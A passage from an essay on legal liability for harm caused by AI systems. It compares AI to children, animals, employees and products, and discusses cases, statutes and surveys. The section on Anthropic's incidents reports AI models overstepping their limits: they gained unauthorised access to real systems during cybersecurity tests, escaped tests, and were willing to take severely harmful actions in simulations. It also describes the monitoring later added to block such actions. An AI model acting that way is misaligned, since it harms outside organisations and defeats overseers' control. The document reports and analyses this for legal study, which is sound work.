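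### A purchasing agent with a known fault

A property manager tells an AI purchasing agent to reorder pipe fittings, but they are out of stock. The developer found in testing that the agent sometimes orders substitutes without checking that they are suitable. The agent buys a substitute fitting that cannot withstand the pressure. The manager's staff install it, it bursts, and water destroys $100,000 worth of goods in the shop below.

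The developer trained the model, the deployer built the purchasing service on it, and the manager is the user. The percentages are illustrative, and a court could reasonably choose others.

| Who knew of the fault, and what they did | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knew and told nobody | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| The developer warned the deployer, which did nothing | 30% | 65% | 5% |
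| The deployer passed on the warning and made the user approve substitutes; the user approved this one without looking | 15% | 20% | 65% |

The fault and the flood are the same in every row, so most of the change in blame comes from attribution. When the developer keeps quiet, the deployer still bears a little of the blame because it could have tested its own service, and the manager bears a little because his staff could have read the rating on the part. Once the deployer has been warned, its failure to act becomes the main fault. The manager's share grows only when he learns of the danger and has a practical way to avoid it.

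The developer always bears some of the responsibility, because it kept supplying a model with a fault that it could have corrected. A warning should count for less when the party giving it could have removed the danger.

These shares may matter less to the shopkeeper than to the defendants. Under joint and several liability, the shopkeeper can collect the full $100,000 from any one defendant, who must then recover the others' shares from them. If each defendant owes only its own share and the manager is insolvent, the shopkeeper loses $65,000 in the last row. Under the French rule, a developer and deployer in the position of parents would owe the full $100,000 in every row, regardless of what anyone knew.

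### The incidents at Anthropic

Notice would also matter in any claim over the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. In each, one of its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse, as is standard in such testing.

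According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic began a review on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. It responded promptly once it knew, especially compared with the Athearns' 11 months of inaction.

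However, a negligent supervisor is also liable for dangers it should have discovered. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, dated from January, and the test runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular could also have reviewed the records more thoroughly, so a court might divide the fault between Anthropic and Irregular.

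It is less clear what notice Anthropic had of the models' own tendencies. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the models behave as intended). By September it had concluded that the models tended to discount evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It had reported milder forms of both problems before. A court as strict about notice as Georgia's was in the case of the two knives might say that the milder behavior gave no warning of anything so serious.

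The loaded pistol is a better comparison. Anthropic had instructed a capable model to attack something and had removed some of its safeguards. This was dangerous enough to call for close supervision even if no model had ever misbehaved.

Anthropic now has much more specific notice. It admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. It has since introduced monitoring that can block dangerous actions during a test, and has asked outside testers to commit to stricter practices.

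In simulations based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behavior outside a simulation, but having measured them, it would find it hard to call another such incident unforeseeable.

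### The defence that the machine acted on its own

Parents can say that a grown child is now responsible for his or her own actions. Air Canada made a similar argument about a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, even if they had already travelled. According to another page of the website, the discount was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

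Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to double-check its answer. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Because the airline was liable for its own carelessness, the tribunal did not need to compare the chatbot with a child.

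California has since ruled out the defence by statute. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) explains that her bill, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, and it covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, which includes all the candidates for the role of parent. The section makes no exception for more advanced systems, so a robot could not free its makers from responsibility by growing up, as Asaro once imagined it might.

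The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The developer of the purchasing agent could not argue in its defence that the agent chose the fitting by itself, but it could show that it had warned the deployer. A company that could not have foreseen what its system did might still escape liability for negligence, so the statute does not solve that part of Asaro's problem.

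No court appears to have applied the section in a published ruling, but a related argument is now before the courts. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law over attacks by its AI agents. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the state criticises talk of a "rogue" agent as a story that lets the company disclaim responsibility for preventable harm. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state can prove this, it will have strong evidence that OpenAI had notice of the risk.

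## Where does the comparison fail, and do other comparisons work better?

The victim of a child's act can sue the child as well as the parents. Michalski (2018), in *How to Sue a Robot*, explains that American courts treat minors as parties in their own right, though a representative acts for them and a judge must approve any settlement. A child can also own things and may one day earn enough to pay damages. A robot is property, so the victim has to sue its owner.

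When careful parents escape liability under the common law, the victim still has a claim against the child. If a careful AI company escaped liability in the same way, the victim might have no claim against anyone. The difference is smaller than it seems because victims seldom get much from a child, but it does affect the choice of rule.

Parents also don't design or sell their children. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people determine a robot's goals and behavior, even if only by deciding how it will acquire its intelligence. Much of the case for leniency to parents depends on their lacking this kind of control. Parents raise the next generation without pay, and few people would want having a child to be a financial gamble. German law also requires parents to respect a child's growing need to act independently. A company has no such duty to its product, and it can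 add the cost of accidents to the product's price.

Companies don't choose their systems' behavior in detail, and training often surprises them, much as children surprise their parents. But a company that doesn't understand its system can delay the release, while parents can't keep a toddler away from other people until they know how the child will behave. Asaro's worry that strict liability would hold back useful machines is a better argument for leniency than this unpredictability, though it doesn't depend on the comparison with parents.

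Children mature on a roughly known schedule, so the law can set age thresholds such as seven and 18. An AI system can become much more capable with one update, or its developer can withdraw it. However, fixed ages only approximate maturity, and Italian courts instead assess the particular child. A regulator could similarly test each new version of a system.

Notice of a dangerous tendency is easier to establish for robots than for children, because one robot's collision is evidence about every robot that runs the same software. A child's habit of throwing knives is not evidence that the neighbours' children do the same.

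An AI system may also be more skilled than its supervisor. Someone who cannot tell whether an AI agent's code is dangerous is in a worse position to supervise it than the Athearns were to supervise their son. Many teenagers know more about computers than their parents do, but the Athearns could understand what was wrong with their son's web page, and the Georgia court thought a jury could blame them for not telling him to delete it. When the supervisor cannot judge the agent's work, negligent entrustment is the better claim.

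Finally, guardians owe duties to the child, but it is disputed whether anyone owes duties to a machine. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that we would owe some to a machine that could give coherent reasons for what it did. On this view, the owner of such a household robot would be wrong to throw it out because they wanted a new one, or to lock it in a closet against its will during a holiday. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, argues, in effect, that people will own whatever they manufacture, and since nobody should own a being of that kind, nobody should manufacture one. This dispute does not affect an injured stranger's claim, because parents' liability to outsiders does not depend on how well they treat the child.

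### Can payment settle a question of blame?

Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions in the field, so it is hard to blame their commanders for everything the children do. They are also too immature to take the blame themselves. Sparrow thinks a sufficiently autonomous weapon would be in the same position. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

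International law does blame the people who recruit child soldiers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight, and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Recruiting and using the children was a crime whatever they went on to do. A commander who deploys a weapon might be guilty of something similar if nobody can be held responsible for what it does.

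Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), doubt that a more sophisticated machine could take the blame itself. They compare robots' agency with that of children, animals and groups. They think that even if engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, it might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired them.

Hakli and Mäkelä take an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above everything else. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life, until their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. The two women now have the same values, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä compare the robot to Beth. Even a robot that learns starts from an objective that people chose, as Hilbert also stresses.

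Genes and upbringing shape people too, but Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, then rejects those values and becomes a peace activist. They think a robot could not abandon the objective that guides its learning. The difference is probably one of degree, since some people never escape their upbringing either. But if they are right, the case for holding companies responsible is stronger, because a company's influence on the machine would not fade as a parent's does.

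Hooker sees a danger in treating designers like parents. We prosecute parents for child abuse, he notes, but not when their children do wrong later in life, even if the parenting was flawed. By the same reasoning, the designers of a badly behaved autonomous machine might escape prosecution, which he calls "a frightening prospect". He would ask which incentives work instead of who is responsible, and he suggests it may sometimes help to make designers pay even when they took every available precaution.

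That is a reasonable basis for compensation, but it does not answer Sparrow. A French father who pays for his child's accident may have done nothing wrong, and paying does not make him answerable for it in Sparrow's sense. Under a negligence rule, whoever was careless is at fault, but if everyone was careful, the victim gets no money and has no one to blame. A legal system probably needs both kinds of rule to ensure compensation and condemn carelessness.

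### Whom do people want to punish?

Many people want to punish the machine as well. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents online. Each read about a harmful act in medicine or war by a supervised or fully autonomous AI program, robot or human. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants rated deserved punishment at an average of 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. The average responsibility ratings were 1.48 for machines and 2.34 for humans.

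The participants did not expect the punishment to achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated its value as retribution at −0.89 and as deterrence at −0.75. They also opposed letting machines hold assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation. But they thought machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55), so some of them may have wanted punishment as a way to correct the machines.

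They held the people around the machine responsible too, including its manufacturer. When the machine was fully autonomous, they blamed its supervisor less but the manufacturer and the others more. For manufacturers at least, this is the reverse of Asaro's idea that a maker's responsibility might end as robots develop.

This early survey predates ChatGPT, and the participants judged short descriptions of machines that most of them had never used. A smaller sample of 244 people, chosen to match the population, gave similar results. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), by Lima and two colleagues, reported three studies with 1,153 participants. Unfair or more harmful outcomes increased the blame for designers and users but had little effect on the blame for the AI. Blame for the AI depended mostly on whether a participant thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

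### A delivery robot injures a passer-by

Suppose a delivery robot swerves to avoid a pushchair on a crowded pavement and knocks over a passer-by, who breaks a hip. A courier company owns and operates the robot, and the manufacturer supplies and updates its software. No robot of this model has hurt anyone before, and nobody can show that either company was careless.

| Comparison | Who pays | What the passer-by must prove |
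|---|---|---|
| Wild animal | The courier company, as keeper | Such robots are dangerous by nature, and that danger caused the injury |
| Domestic animal | The courier company, as owner | The company knew, or had reason to know, that this robot was unusually dangerous |
| Employee | Probably the courier company, as employer | The robot did something in the course of its work that would be a tort if a human did it |
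| Product, United States | The manufacturer | A defect in manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury |
| Product, European Union | The manufacturer | A defect caused the injury, though a court may presume this in hard cases |

In "Robots as Animals" (2009), Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed comparing robots to animals, mainly domestic ones, which are more predictable than wild ones. At common law, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous, which lawyers call the "one free bite" rule. Under this rule, the passer-by would recover nothing, because this was the first accident. The next victim would have a much better claim against any company that had heard of the accident and still ran the same software.

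In this case, the distinction between wild and domestic animals decides whether the passer-by is paid, although Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the distinction adds nothing because both comparisons will usually lead to strict liability. Her better objection is that people train every AI system for a task, which is a kind of domestication, yet even a harmless-looking system can be unpredictable. A court would therefore have little basis for classing the robot as wild or domestic.

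Lior prefers to compare AI with an employee who has no money. The employer pays even when it is not at fault, because it can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the robot. She rejects the comparison with children partly because it is hard to say who the parent would be. But her own model has much the same problem with identifying the employer, since a courier company may give a robot its orders while the manufacturer controls how it carries them out.

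Michalski objects that employees and other agents agree to their role, and that this agreement limits what the employer is liable for. A robot cannot agree to anything, so everything it did would count as the employer's act. That would benefit a passer-by harmed by the robot. It would also solve Asaro's problem of the robot on a "frolic", the legal term for acting outside the job, because everything the robot did would count as part of its job.

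A bigger difficulty is that employers are liable only for their employees' torts. A careful human courier might also have swerved to avoid the pushchair, and then the employer would owe nothing. The French rule on parents does not require the child to have committed a tort, so it would help the passer-by more.

Under American product liability law, the passer-by could argue that this robot departed from its intended design, that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, or that the manufacturer gave inadequate warnings. Lior thinks all three would be hard to prove. The robot probably worked as its makers intended, and nobody may be able to explain its decision well enough to show that another design would have avoided the injury. A manufacturer can also easily satisfy the duty to warn with a long list of possible dangers, though a warning in the courier company's manual would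 not help a passer-by.

Plaintiffs sometimes win. In 2025 a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is more favourable to victims. It applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI. The passer-by would not have to prove negligence, but would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may then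 try to rebut the presumption.

The directive also deals with much of Asaro's problem of unpredictability. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and the preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The passer-by could also still lose the case if the swerve was as safe as anyone could expect.

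American law has been less clear on whether software counts as a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into a harmful dependence. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

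### Is any single comparison enough?

Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, thinks the law should choose a different comparison for each kind of AI. He places tools at one end of a continuum and adult humans at the other, with corporations, animals and children in between. A system's place depends mainly on how unpredictable it is, how much agency it has, and how much people respond to it as they would to a person. He rates children high on all three, but rates self-driving cars low and compares them with domestic animals.

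Cofone rejects comparing a self-driving car to a child because it would lead courts to ask whether the manufacturer had supervised the car properly. He thinks the law should instead encourage careful design before the car is sold. This was sensible for the cars of 2018, but the law has less need to choose between design and supervision for today's AI agents. Many run on their developer's servers, so the developer can both design them carefully and watch what they do. They are also less predictable than Cofone's car, so his own scale might now place some of them nearer to children.

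The best comparison can also depend on the legal question. When Cofone asks whether Apple should be responsible for criminal advice from its assistant Siri, he looks at how predictable the advice was. If Siri deceived its user, he would look at how readily people trust it. But his ratings are rough, and two judges could easily rate the same delivery robot differently. Michalski concludes that no existing model fits, and proposes that courts and legislators write new rules for lawsuits over robots, borrowing from several models. This would avoid bad comparisons, but he admits it would be cumbersome and probably confusing.

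Bryson would treat robots like other tools and sees no need for a new category. If a tool causes damage, its operator is ordinarily responsible, or its manufacturer if it was badly made. When she calls robots "slaves", she means "servants you own", not people. She worries that humanising robots will help institutions avoid their obligations, as automation already can. For example, when a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi. Asaro similarly warned in 2006 against treating robots as moral agents too early.

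Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that the law must treat an AI system as either an object or a person. A person could be "fictional", like a corporation, which the law creates and can dissolve, or "non-fictional", like a human being, whose basic rights the law recognises and cannot simply take away. They think object status is adequate for the systems of 2025, but that recognising some very humanlike future systems as non-fictional persons might make the law more coherent. They reject mixed categories, and give slavery as the worst example, since the law treated slaves as people for some purposes and as property for others.

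Asaro's use of the child as a midpoint between tool and moral agent has a problem. A child may be partway to moral responsibility, but in modern law even a newborn is fully a person. A machine could not be halfway to personhood in the same sense. Legislators could still borrow the rules on parents while treating the robot as an object.
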